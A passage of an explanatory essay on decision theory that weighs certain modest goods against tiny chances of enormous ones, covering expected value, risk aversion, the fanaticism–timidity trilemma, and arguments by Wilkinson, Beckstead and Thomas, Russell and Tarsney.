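# Choosing between a likely modest good and an unlikely great one

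## The choice and the standard rule for making it

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. One of its hardest problems is whether to choose a modest good that is nearly certain or an enormous good that is very unlikely. Gamblers and investors face this problem with their own money. The choice matters morally when other people's lives are at stake, because whoever tries for the enormous good will probably help nobody.

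Three options make the problem concrete:

- The safe option saves 1 life for certain.
- The 1% option has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise saves nobody.
- The one-in-a-billion option has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives (10¹²), counting the lives of future people, and otherwise saves nobody.

A safe bet is an option that gives a modest good for sure, or nearly so, while a long shot has a small probability of giving a very great good and otherwise gives little or nothing. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen presents a safe bet and a long shot with a 1% chance of success as two charities competing for the same donation, a case she takes from Carlsmith and Balasubramanian.

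The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by that result's probability. If value is the number of lives saved, the safe option has an expected value of 1 × 1 = 1, the 1% option has 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the one-in-a-billion option has 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000. So the rule favours the one-in-a-billion option, although that option almost always saves nobody. "Expected" is a misleading word here, because nobody who takes that option should expect 1,000 survivors. Fanaticism is the thesis that any probability of a good, however small, can beat a sure thing if the good is great enough.

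Choices of this form are ordinary. An asteroid big enough to wipe out most species hits the Earth about once in a hundred million years, so the chance of one hitting in the coming century is about one in a million. The money for finding and deflecting such an asteroid would almost surely do more good in a hospital. People spend it on telescopes anyway, and empirical studies such as Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021) have tried to estimate how much good that spending does.

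Another example is a student who wonders whether to join her country's diplomatic service in the hope of preventing a nuclear war. Her career is unlikely to make the difference between war and peace, even though war itself may not be so improbable, and she could be a good doctor instead.

Donations to speculative research can also involve this choice. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson gives the example of Katharine McCormick, a philanthropist who had to decide whether to fund work on an oral contraceptive pill. People still tell her story because the work succeeded. Donors whose projects failed are harder to find in the histories, so her case is evidence that people face such choices, but it can't tell us how often unlikely projects succeed.

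### Value, utility and risk

In decision theory, an outcome is everything that matters about how things turn out. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability. The 1% option is a prospect with two outcomes, "1,000 people live" with probability 0.01 and "nobody lives" with probability 0.99.

Probability here usually means degree of belief, or how confident the chooser is that something will happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, expected utility theorists commonly read it this way, though the mathematics works equally well with objective chances or with whatever confidence the evidence warrants. The reading matters for the real cases. Craters give some record of how often asteroids strike, but the would-be diplomat has no such record for her chance of averting a war, so any number she writes down expresses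 a judgement.

If a prospect has outcomes with values v₁, v₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Most decision theorists defend something weaker than maximising this sum. They put a utility in place of each value. Utility is the number that the theory gives an outcome before averaging, and it need not be proportional to the outcome's value:

expected utility = p₁u(v₁) + p₂u(v₂) + …

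A better outcome still gets a higher utility. How much higher is up to the function u, which can level off as value grows.

The idea began with money in 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli argued that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000, but a pauper could not. The ticket's expected payout is 10,000 ducats for both men. But an extra ducat means less to a person the more ducats he already has, so for the pauper the possible gain doesn't make up for the possible loss.

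Unlike ducats, lives don't seem to become less valuable as their number grows, since the thousandth person saved has as much to lose as the first. Wilkinson argues similarly that curing one more person of blindness is just as valuable however many others have regained their sight. On this view, value rises in proportion to the number of people saved. A chooser whose utility still levels off is showing risk aversion, which means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected amount, rather than treating the later lives as less valuable. She would rather save 10 people for certain than take the 1% option, whose expected value is also 10.

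Economists represent risk aversion by a utility function that bends downward in this way. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook of decision theory, raises an objection that is hard to dismiss. The single curve has to represent both how much a person cares about an additional pound and how much she dislikes uncertainty, and these look like separate facts about her. She might value every penny equally and still hate to gamble.

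### What the axioms settle

Why average utilities at all? The best-known answer comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 derived the practice from conditions on a person's preferences among prospects. In the textbook's list there are five:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
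- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble that gives A with some probability, and otherwise C, is at least as good as one that gives B with that probability, and otherwise C.
- Reduction: a lottery whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries counts the same as one simple lottery with the same overall probabilities.

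Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms ranks prospects as if by their expected utility, for some utility function. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as on a temperature scale. The usual defence of the axioms is that people who violate them can make a series of trades, each of which looks attractive, and end up with a result plainly worse than one they could have had.

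The theorem does not specify the shape of the utility function. The table below shows how the three options rank under three different shapes. The figures are expected utilities and can be compared only within a row.

| Utility of saving v lives | Safe option | 1% option | One-in-a-billion option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | one-in-a-billion option |
| √v | 1 | 0.32 | 0.001 | safe option |
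| v / (v + 1,000) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000000001 | 1% option |

The straight line ranks the options by expected value, and the square root reverses that ranking completely. The function in the last row, which approaches a ceiling of 1 as the number of lives grows, ranks the 1% option first. All three choosers satisfy every axiom, so the theorem neither requires nor forbids taking the one-in-a-billion option. Getting from expected utility to expected value requires a further premise, that utility ought to be proportional to value, which doesn't follow from von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

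Independence is also more questionable than it looks. The economist Maurice Allais devised the standard problem for it, and the textbook's version uses an urn with 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. People first choose between £1,000 if the ball drawn is green or blue and £1,200 if it is green. Many choose the £1,200. The second offer adds £1,000 on red to both options, so the choice is now between a certain £1,000 and a gamble that pays £1,000 on red, £1,200 on green and nothing on blue. Many of the same people now choose the certain £1,000.

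The switch violates independence, because the same thing was added to both options. No utility function for money produces the switch, so if it is reasonable, there is a reasonable kind of risk aversion that no such function can capture.

### The long-run argument

A more direct defence of expected value relies on repetition. By the law of large numbers, as a series of independent, identical gambles gets longer, the probability that the average gain is close to the expected value of a single gamble approaches 1. So a policy of maximising expected value should eventually gain more than other policies.

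As a fair coin is tossed more times, the share of tails quickly gets close to half. The chance that tails make up 40% of the tosses or fewer is 0.377 in ten tosses and 0.028 in a hundred. In a thousand tosses, it is below one in a million.

Suppose someone faces 1,000 independent choices between saving one person for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Taking the safe option every time saves exactly 1,000 people, while taking the 1% option every time saves 10,000 on average. One success in the series would tie with the safe option, and two or more would save more people. The probability of no success is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%, and the probability of exactly one is about 0.044%, so the 1% option has about a 99.95% chance of saving more people. After only 69 choices, it is already more likely than not to be ahead.

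If the chooser instead takes the one-in-a-billion option 1,000 times, the probability of at least one success is about one in a million. If none succeeds, the chooser has passed up 1,000 certain rescues and saved nobody. At least one success becomes more likely than not only after about 693 million choices, or 1.9 million years at one choice a day.

By the law of large numbers, the average does converge on 1,000 lives per choice, but this takes longer than any chooser has. The textbook applies the long-run argument to mixed series of decisions only where the probabilities and utilities are "not too extreme", and those of the one-in-a-billion option are very extreme. The long-run argument therefore supports the 1% option over the safe option, but it does not support the one-in-a-billion option.

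A defender might instead pool the choices of many people. If a billion people each took an independent one-in-a-billion option, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. But each success would also have to save additional people. If every option would save the same trillion future people, whose existence depends on humanity getting through this century, a second success would save nobody new.

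Independence between the gambles matters for smaller stakes too. The textbook gives the example of a startup that pays back ten times the investment with probability 20% and otherwise loses it. An investor who gets a fresh £100,000 every year for ten years, and puts each year's money into a new startup of this kind, has an 89% chance of doing at least as well as if she had kept the cash. An investor who stakes her entire fortune each time turns ten fairly good bets into a long shot, and has a 99.99999% chance of being bankrupt after ten rounds. Her expected wealth is still more than a thousand times what she began with, but all of it comes from the one-in-ten-million chance that she wins every round.

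People choose a career only once or a few times, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, and it isn't clear why averages over imaginary repetitions should matter to a single choice. The natural reply is that the average needn't be over repetitions of the same gamble. A life contains a great many risky choices, and perhaps we should look for the best plan for all of them together.

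Wilkinson proves that, for a wide class of utility functions, if enough other risky choices follow, even a risk-averse chooser does best by taking the option with the higher expected value now.

The number of repetitions needed to make the gamble preferable depends on the chooser and the odds. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a one-in-100 chance of curing 101, which cures 1.01 people on average. Someone who averages the square root of the number cured prefers the gamble only in a series of more than 2,540. With a logarithmic utility function the series must reach 5,060, and with an exponential one no series is long enough. The 1% option has a much larger advantage over the safe option, so the square-root chooser needs only eleven repetitions to prefer it.

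But Wilkinson also shows that, for any fixed number of later choices, some decision has stakes high enough for a moderately risk-averse person to still prefer the safe bet. His examples of such rare decisions include McCormick's decision and Norman Borlaug's choice to research new breeds of wheat. The student thinking about the diplomatic service is in much the same position. She may never face another choice of that size, and her other later choices are too small to average out its risk.

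## Why every rule has an unwelcome consequence

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that any way of ranking gambles with tiny chances of enormous payoffs has at least one of three consequences, all hard to accept. This applies even if utility levels off towards a ceiling. That view seems sensible because someone who holds it can take the 1% option and still turn down the one-in-a-billion option.

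The argument imagines a dying person in a world with no afterlife. God gives the person a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. Ten times as much life seems worth a one-in-a-thousand risk, so the person accepts, and the devil makes another offer. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

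| Trades made | Happy years on the ticket | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under one half |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | just under 1% |
| 20,713 | 10²⁰⁷¹³ | just under one in a billion |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than one in 10²¹ |

Each of the devil's 50,000 trades looks like an improvement, but by accepting them all, the person gives up a sure year of life and almost certainly dies that night.

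The puzzle doesn't seem to depend on wanting to live for an absurdly long time. In a *Summary* of the paper, Tomi Francis gives a version in which the tickets save other people's lives. The first ticket saves 1 life for certain, and the devil then offers 10 lives with probability 0.999, then 100 lives, and so on. A person might reasonably not care about her ten-billionth year, but other people's lives don't seem to lose value in this way.

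### The trilemma

The general argument covers any good that comes in amounts and has no largest finite amount, such as years of life or lives saved. The three possible consequences are:

- Fanaticism: for any finite good x, however great, and any positive probability p, however small, there is a finite good y such that a chance p of y is better than x for sure.
- Timidity: under any standard of closeness, there are a finite good x and two close positive probabilities, p and a smaller q, such that for every finite good y, however great, a chance p of x is no worse than a chance q of y.
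- Non-transitivity: there are prospects A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

Beckstead and Thomas use the name "recklessness" for fanaticism, because other writers had attached the word "fanaticism" to several related ideas.

A standard of closeness specifies when two probabilities are close enough that a fall from one to the other counts as slight. "Within 0.1% of each other" is one standard, and "within a trillionth of each other" is stricter. A standard has to meet two conditions. First, if p is close to q, then q is close to p. Second, every probability has some interval around it, perhaps a very narrow one, in which all the numbers are close to it.

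The words "under any standard" make timidity a strong claim. Someone is timid only if, however strictly we define "slight", there is some slight fall in probability that no prize would make up for. Refusing to let a probability fall from 1 to 0.5, whatever the prize, does not by itself meet this definition, because halving a probability is not a slight fall. But the trilemma implies that anyone who refuses this and has transitive preferences must be timid.

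To prove this, take any sure good x and any positive probability p, and suppose that timidity is false.

1. Since timidity is false, there is a standard of closeness under which some greater good always makes up for a slight fall in probability.
2. Choose a descending series of probabilities from 1 to p, each close to the next under that standard.
3. Start with x for sure. By step 1, there is a good x₁ that makes the next prospect in the series better than x for sure, then a good x₂ that makes the one after that better still, and so on down to probability p.
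4. If transitivity holds, the last prospect in the series is better than x for sure.

Since x and p could be anything, this is fanaticism. So anyone who rejects fanaticism has to accept timidity or give up transitivity. The proof doesn't depend on the particular numbers in the devil's example.

Step 2 works because the interval from p to 1 is compact, so a finite number of slight falls is enough to take the probability from 1 to p. Some series of slight falls do stall. If each fall covers half of the remaining distance to 0.5, the probability goes from 1 to 0.75, then to 0.625, and never reaches 0.5. But every number in some interval around 0.5 is close to 0.5. Once the probability is inside that interval, one slight fall can take it to exactly 0.5 and another can take it lower. Someone who declares that she will never accept a probability below 0.5, whatever the devil offers, is refusing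 a slight fall across that line under every standard of closeness, which makes her timid.

The proof doesn't show that anyone has to choose the one-in-a-billion option. If the probability fell by 0.1% with each trade, it would take about 20,700 trades to get from one certain life to a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion lives, and each trade would add only 0.13% to the number of lives. A person could turn those trades down and still accept the devil's, which add 900%. Fanaticism implies only that some prize is large enough to be worth choosing at those odds.

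Timidity can arise at quite ordinary probabilities. Suppose the chooser who ranks the 1% option first, whose utility for saving v lives is v / (v + 1,000), is offered the tickets that save lives. She accepts six trades and holds a 99.4% chance of saving a million people. Saving a million has a utility of about 0.999001, and no prize can exceed 1. The seventh trade would cut her probability by 0.1%, so even a prize with a utility of 1 would be worth only 0.999 after the cut. She therefore refuses the trade for ten million lives, and would refuse it for any other number.

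Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares decision theories to classical mechanics, which works well for moderate sizes and speeds but fails at the extremes. This chooser could similarly say that her rule is meant for ordinary cases, but a 99.4% chance is not extreme, and a large public health programme could save a million lives. She could raise her ceiling so that the refusal comes later, but she would then have to accept longer shots.

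The trilemma doesn't settle which of its consequences to accept. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson argues for accepting fanaticism, partly because rejecting it means rejecting either transitivity or a weak principle about trade-offs. Beckstead and Thomas find serious problems with both fanaticism and timidity.

### Why unlimited value leads to fanaticism

Expected value theory ranks prospects by a single number, so its ranking is always transitive. The theory is fanatical if value has no upper bound and timid if value has one.

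Value has no upper bound if, for any good x and any number n, some finite good is more than n times as valuable as x. Suppose this is true, and take any sure good x and any positive probability p. Let n be 1/p. Then there is a good y with v(y) > v(x)/p, and so

p × v(y) > v(x).

A chance p of y has a higher expected value than the sure good, so the gamble is better, a conclusion known as fanaticism.

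The converse also holds. If fanaticism is true, then for any good x and any n greater than 1, there is a good y such that a 1/n chance of y is better than x for sure. The expected value of that chance, v(y)/n, must be greater than v(x), so y is more than n times as valuable as x. Fanaticism and unbounded value are therefore equivalent under expected value theory.

The same proof holds for expected utility if we replace value with utility. The chooser who averages the square root of the lives saved is also a fanatic, because the square root has no upper bound, although she seems the most cautious of the choosers and prefers the safe option to both long shots. She would give up the certainty of saving one life for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving more than 10¹⁸ people. Risk aversion prevents fanaticism in an expected utility maximiser only if it is strong enough to put an upper bound on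 utility.

This makes it hard for many moral theories to avoid fanaticism. On the most natural reading of utilitarianism, helping n people by a given amount is n times as good as helping one, so there is no upper bound on how good an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas point out that giving priority to the worst off, or counting equality as a separate good, doesn't automatically create a bound.

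### Small chances of enormous harm

The devil could also deal in suffering. A year of agony for certain seems less bad than ten years with probability 0.999, which seems less bad than a hundred years with probability 0.998. If each prospect in the series is worse than the one before, then by transitivity the last one, a less than one-in-10²¹ chance of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, is worse than a certain year of agony. The negative versions of the two theses are:

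- Negative fanaticism: for any finite harm x and any positive probability p, there is a finite harm y such that a chance p of y is worse than x for sure.
- Negative timidity: under any standard of closeness, there are a finite harm x and two close positive probabilities, p and a smaller q, such that for every finite harm y, a chance p of x is no better than a chance q of y.

Many people find negative fanaticism easier to accept than positive fanaticism, probably because it resembles insurance. Homeowners who buy insurance accept a small certain loss to protect themselves from an unlikely large one, and we consider them prudent. Giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a huge one seems more like spending the rent on lottery tickets.

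The comparison with insurance is weaker than it seems. Premiums are small and house fires are fairly common, whereas a negative fanatic would accept a century of agony to remove a one-in-10²¹ chance of something sufficiently worse. Beckstead and Thomas think that, for many kinds of value, negative fanaticism is about as counterintuitive as positive fanaticism.

A better reason to accept it is that negative timidity is so unattractive. Under expected value theory, negative timidity requires a limit to how bad things can get, but an extra year of agony doesn't seem to matter less just because many others came before it. When the harms are worst, a negatively timid person will also sometimes risk a vastly greater harm in exchange for a very slightly lower probability of harm.

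Whether an outcome counts as a gain or a loss also depends on the baseline. Someone who pays for asteroid defences could say she is buying a small chance of a long human future, or that she is insuring against the loss of one.

### Tarsney's definition

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defines fanaticism without a fixed baseline. His positive thesis applies to any two outcomes, one better than the other, and any positive probability p. It says that rationality requires there to be some third outcome so good that the chooser prefers any gamble with at least a probability p of it, and the worse outcome otherwise, to getting the better outcome for sure.

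Under the negative thesis, the mirror image of the positive one, some third outcome must be so bad that she would accept the worse outcome for certain rather than a gamble with probability p or higher of the terrible outcome and the better outcome otherwise. Tarsney calls the two theses together Narrow Fanaticism.

Since the baseline can vary, someone who loses the gamble may end up with something much worse than nothing. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) describes a choice between a very good future for all sentient life on Earth, lasting hundreds of millions of years, and a gamble with a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of an even better future and otherwise instant annihilation. Fanaticism implies that some future would be good enough to justify the gamble. The clause about higher probabilities excludes a strange chooser who would take a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize but turn down a one-in-a-million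 chance of the same prize. The 2023 definition was nearly identical to the 2026 one but didn't restrict the outcomes to finite ones.

The definition is narrow because it requires one option to be certain, and real choices seldom include such an option. A voter, for example, slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning, which may already have been close to a half.

The most important difference from Beckstead and Thomas is that Tarsney's thesis is about what rationality requires of a person's preferences, rather than about which prospects are better. This leaves room for permissivism, a middle position on which rationality requires neither fanatical preferences nor the opposite. But each person still faces the trilemma, because if her own preferences are transitive and not fanatical, the proof shows that they are timid. Having no preference between two tickets doesn't help her, since timidity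 requires only that she not think the ticket with the slightly higher probability is worse.

### Giving up transitivity

The remaining possibility is that each ticket is better than the one before, yet the last is not better than the first. The philosopher Larry Temkin has made the fullest case for taking this kind of view seriously. *Rethinking the Good* (Temkin 2014), a short account of his book of the same name, relies on what he calls spectrum arguments. In one, each pain in a series is slightly milder than the last but lasts far longer. Each seems worse than the one before it, yet the very long, mild ache at the end doesn't seem worse than the torture at the beginning.

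Temkin's explanation is that the goodness of an outcome may depend on what we compare it with. Neighbouring pains are about equally intense, so duration decides between them, but torture and a mild ache differ so much in intensity that duration hardly counts. The devil's tickets would work the same way. Neighbouring tickets have almost the same probability of winning, so we compare their prizes, but the first and last tickets differ so much in probability that this outweighs the difference in prizes.

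One objection to the argument about pain is that the series has a break somewhere, where torture gives way to mere discomfort. This objection is harder to make about the tickets because, as Beckstead and Thomas note, there is no natural border between high and low probabilities.

The usual reply to Temkin is that people with cyclic preferences can be exploited. Suppose someone prefers each ticket to the one before, but also prefers the first ticket to the last. After 50,000 trades, the devil offers to exchange her last ticket for the original year, minus one hour. She agrees, and he starts the trades again. She loses an hour each round, so after 8,760 rounds she has lost the whole year.

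She could see this coming and refuse to trade. Temkin can also answer that the devil's scheme shows only that acting on such preferences is unwise, not that "better than" must be transitive. This seems right, but it doesn't help her decide what to do. If the devil laid all 50,001 tickets on the table and let her pick one, each would be worse than some other ticket.

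## The case for taking long shots

If value has no upper bound, expected value theory implies fanaticism. This short argument for taking long shots won't persuade anyone who rejects the theory for favouring them. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, therefore argues from weaker premises, which a risk-averse person could also accept.

His opening case, Dyson's Wager, is a choice between giving $2,000 to one of two charities. One distributes bednets and would certainly use the money to prevent one death from malaria. The other studies how to build computers from positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, as the physicist Freeman Dyson first proposed. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, these computers could run happy minds like ours forever. The donation has a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, of making the research succeed.

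The research could lead to infinitely many happy lives, but the wager doesn't depend on infinity. If fanaticism is true, some finite number of lives would be enough to make the research the better choice at those odds, and infinitely many would be better still.

Most people would buy the bednets. Wilkinson doubts that this intuition is reliable, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Barrett answers that reflection strengthens the resistance to fanaticism. The studies also seem to be better evidence against ignoring a 1% chance than against ignoring a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

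### Multiplying the stakes

One of Wilkinson's arguments uses a principle he calls Scale Independence. If one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply the value of every outcome in both by the same positive number. Someone who would rather have a 90% chance of saving two people than save one for certain should also prefer a 90% chance of saving 200 to saving 100 for certain.

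A chooser whose utility for saving v lives is v / (v + 1,000) violates this principle. She prefers a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people to saving one person for certain. But if we multiply the lives in both options by 1,000, she prefers saving 1,000 people for certain to a 1% chance of saving a million.

Rejecting fanaticism can conflict with Scale Independence. Suppose a man refuses to give up saving one life for certain in exchange for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of people, but would give up a smaller good, such as curing a headache, for a chance of that kind. If we multiply the stakes in the second choice until the sure good is worth a life, he will change his mind, which violates the principle.

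Or perhaps he wouldn't give up even a trivial sure good for a one-in-a-billion chance of a great one. Then there must be two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as we like, where saving a trillion people at the lower probability is no better than curing a headache at the higher one. Otherwise a series of small trades would lead him down to one in a billion.

Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism, but violating Scale Independence seems easier to accept. A person might gamble with one life but refuse to gamble with a thousand, because she is more cautious when more people could die. Wilkinson objects that value has no natural unit, so a ranking that depends on scale relies on something the theory of value doesn't contain. But lives come in units that the cautious person can count.

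### A thousand small steps

Each of the devil's trades puts the whole prize at risk, when the prize is already enormous. A timid person can therefore say that even a slightly lower chance of getting it is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer this objection with a raffle in which each step puts only one life at risk.

A golden ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and if it wins, a mechanism saves 1,000 people. We can redesign the mechanism to save 10,000, but the new design fails 1% of the time and then saves only 999. We can keep redesigning it, each time multiplying the number saved when it works by ten and reducing the number saved when it fails by one. In every version, there is a 90% chance that the ticket loses and nobody is saved.

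| Redesigns | Lives saved with probability 0.099 | Lives saved with probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 999 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰³ | 0 |

Each redesign looks like a clear improvement. By transitivity, a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people is better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. Beckstead and Thomas can construct a similar series for any case in which a timid theory implies that a slightly lower probability isn't worth accepting, so the theory also implies that at least one step in the series is not an improvement.

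The chooser whose utility has a ceiling accepts six redesigns but refuses the seventh, which would raise the main prize from one billion lives to ten billion and lower the number saved in a failure from 994 to 993. The main prize is 99 times as likely as the failure, yet she would refuse to risk that one life however large the prize became. This is harder to defend than turning down the devil, because she is protecting only one life rather than something enormous.

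### Distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

Timidity can also make a choice depend on people whom it doesn't affect. Beckstead and Thomas show this with three prospects for creating happy lives, where q is less than a trillionth of p, and N is a trillion times n:

| Prospect | Lives with probability p | Lives with probability q | Lives otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n | 0 | 0 |
| B | n | n | 0 |
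| C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

B gives some chance of n lives, and C gives a slightly lower chance of a much larger number. If timidity is true, C is not better than B in at least one such case.

Suppose that the n lives in the first column would be in another galaxy, and that nothing we do affects them. A is then what happens if we do nothing. Choosing B adds a chance q of n lives here, while choosing C adds a chance p of N lives here. C offers a trillion times as many new lives as B, with more than a trillion times the probability, yet a timid person still doesn't think C is better.

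In Wilkinson's Egyptology Objection, the unaffected people lived in the past. Philosophers first used this objection against the view that we should maximise average welfare. On that view, whether to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives count towards the average. Wilkinson uses it against a ranking of prospects that violates Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of two prospects never changes which is better.

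Bounded utility usually violates it. Suppose the chooser with the ceiling counts past lives in her total, each worth as much as a life saved. If there have been 5 billion good lives, she ranks the 1% option first. If there have been 100 billion, she ranks the one-in-a-billion option first, because her utility curve bends less sharply at such a large total. Learning how many people lived in the past could therefore change which people she chooses to rescue today.

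Barrett, who rejects fanaticism, makes much the same complaint about bounded utility. In his example, you almost certainly live in a world of 10¹⁰ people, but there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that you are the only person who exists. One option adds 10⁶⁰ happy lives if the other people exist, and the other adds a single happy life if you are alone. If 10¹⁰ lives already bring utility close enough to its upper bound, bounded utility favours the second option. Barrett calls this verdict "worse than fanatical" and looks for another way to be moderate.

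### What the Indus Valley could teach us

Keeping Background Independence doesn't remove the problem, according to Wilkinson. His Indology Objection concerns the Indus Valley Civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE. Archaeologists know less about it than about ancient Egypt, so there is more left to learn. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose fanaticism is false. Then there are a sure good and a probability p such that no long shot with probability p is better than the sure good.
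2. By Background Independence, this remains true when we add any fixed amount of past value to both options.
3. But if we are uncertain enough about the past, some long shot with probability p, together with that uncertain past, stochastically dominates the sure good together with the same past. For every level of total value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching it, and for some level a higher chance.
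4. So the long shot is better now, although we know that we would withdraw this judgement after learning the value of the past, whatever it turned out to be.

Step 3 is the surprising step. Suppose the safe option saves one life for certain. Saving that life brings total value up to a given level only if the rest of the world falls short of that level by less than one life. If our uncertainty about the value of the rest of the world is spread widely enough, this is less likely than the long shot succeeding when the world would otherwise have fallen short. Wilkinson's example is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. A scale (a measure of the curve's width) of a billion lives is enough for the one-in-a-billion option to dominate the safe one.

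Someone who rejects fanaticism would then have to choose the long shot, or spend years on archaeology before they could choose the safe bet. Wilkinson thinks this is irrational, since that person already knows what they would conclude.

### Russell's reply to both arguments

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) finds a general principle behind each of these arguments and shows that fanatics can't consistently accept either principle.

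The argument from distant galaxies seems to rely on Separability, the principle that one prospect is better than another if and only if it is still better when we add the same distant prospect to both. Russell tests this with a fair coin that we toss until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, a lottery W creates w = 2ⁿ happy lives. A separate bonus coin determines how many lives two other lotteries, X and Y, create.

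| Lottery | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | w | w |
| X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| W here and W far away | 2w | 2w |
| X here and Y far away | 2w | 2w |

W has a 1/2 chance of creating 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7 and so on, so W is better than either. By Separability, W here and W far away should be better than X here and Y far away. But as the last two rows show, the two combinations create the same number of lives however the coins land.

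If only the number of happy lives matters, Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance. The argument from distant galaxies needs Separability only for prospects with finitely many outcomes, and this restricted version is consistent with stochastic dominance. Russell worries that the restriction has no independent motivation. If distant lives are irrelevant because we can't affect them, it shouldn't matter how many outcomes the lottery over them has.

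Beckstead and Thomas allowed for modest failures of Separability and objected only to the dramatic ones that timidity brings. Their case against timidity therefore still holds as a comparison of drawbacks, but it can no longer rest on a rule that distant events never matter, because a fanatic has to break that rule too.

Russell traces the Indology Objection to a principle he calls Negative Reflection. If one prospect would not be better than another whatever the answer to some question, then it isn't better before we know the answer. Wilkinson's opponent violates this principle by choosing the long shot before the excavation.

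Fanatics violate Negative Reflection as well. Fanaticism implies that some gambles are better than every outcome they could have. Take two independent gambles of this kind, A and B, where A's outcomes are slightly better than B's. Every outcome of A is worse than gamble B, so by Negative Reflection, A is not better than B. But A stochastically dominates B, so A is better. The premises of the Indology Objection therefore contradict one another.

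Negative Reflection is also hard to accept in more ordinary choices. Suppose that neither a wilderness hike nor a moving one-person show is better than the other, and that adding a free sticker to the hike doesn't change this. One gamble gives the hike and a sticker on heads and the show on tails. Another gives the show on heads and the hike alone on tails. The gamble with the sticker seems better, yet however the coin lands, its result is no better than the other's. Russell prefers to deny that such goods are incomparable, but he notes that the more standard response is to give up Negative Reflection.

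A weaker principle can revive the argument. According to the Sure Thing Principle, if two prospects are equally good supposing some event doesn't happen, then whichever is better supposing it does happen is better overall. Russell proves that the Sure Thing Principle, Background Independence, stochastic dominance and some further assumptions about value together imply positive or negative fanaticism.

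For example, the utility function −2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of happy lives, avoids positive fanaticism because it never rises above 0. It also satisfies Background Independence, because adding the same number of lives to every outcome multiplies all the expected utilities by the same amount. But someone who uses it prefers one happy life for certain to an even chance of none or two, and by Background Independence she must be just as cautious when the totals are negative. Her utility therefore falls more and more steeply as n drops below zero, with no lower bound, which makes her a negative fanatic.

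Several consistent positions remain, and each requires giving up something different. In the table below, "compensation" is the assumption that enough extra value in one part of the world can always make up for a loss in another.

| Position | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Fanaticism | Separability and Negative Reflection, at least when a prospect has infinitely many outcomes |
| Bounded utility for the world's total value | Separability and Background Independence |
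| A separate bound for each part of the world | Compensation |
| Stochastic dominance as the only rule | Separability, Negative Reflection and many comparisons between prospects |

The separate bounds are an odd solution, because another galaxy could get so close to its bound on value that no number of further happy lives there would make up for a large loss in ours.

The last position is a theory of Tarsney's that Russell discusses. When neither of two prospects dominates the other, the theory doesn't rank them, so by itself a long shot is neither better nor worse than a safe bet. Tarsney can therefore resist the argument from the Sure Thing Principle without becoming timid, by denying one of its further assumptions, that an even chance of a good or a bad outcome must be good, bad or neutral overall.

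### Rescuing people from a volcano

In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk argues for fanaticism only about rescues. In one example, a volcano threatens a small island with one resident and a large island with four, and a captain has time to sail to only one of them. The captain is certain to reach the small island but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one.

First suppose the captain knows the names of all five people but has lost the address book, so each is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Sailing there gives everyone a 1/5 chance of survival. Sailing to the large island gives everyone a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance. It seems better to sail to the large island, since this improves every person's chances.

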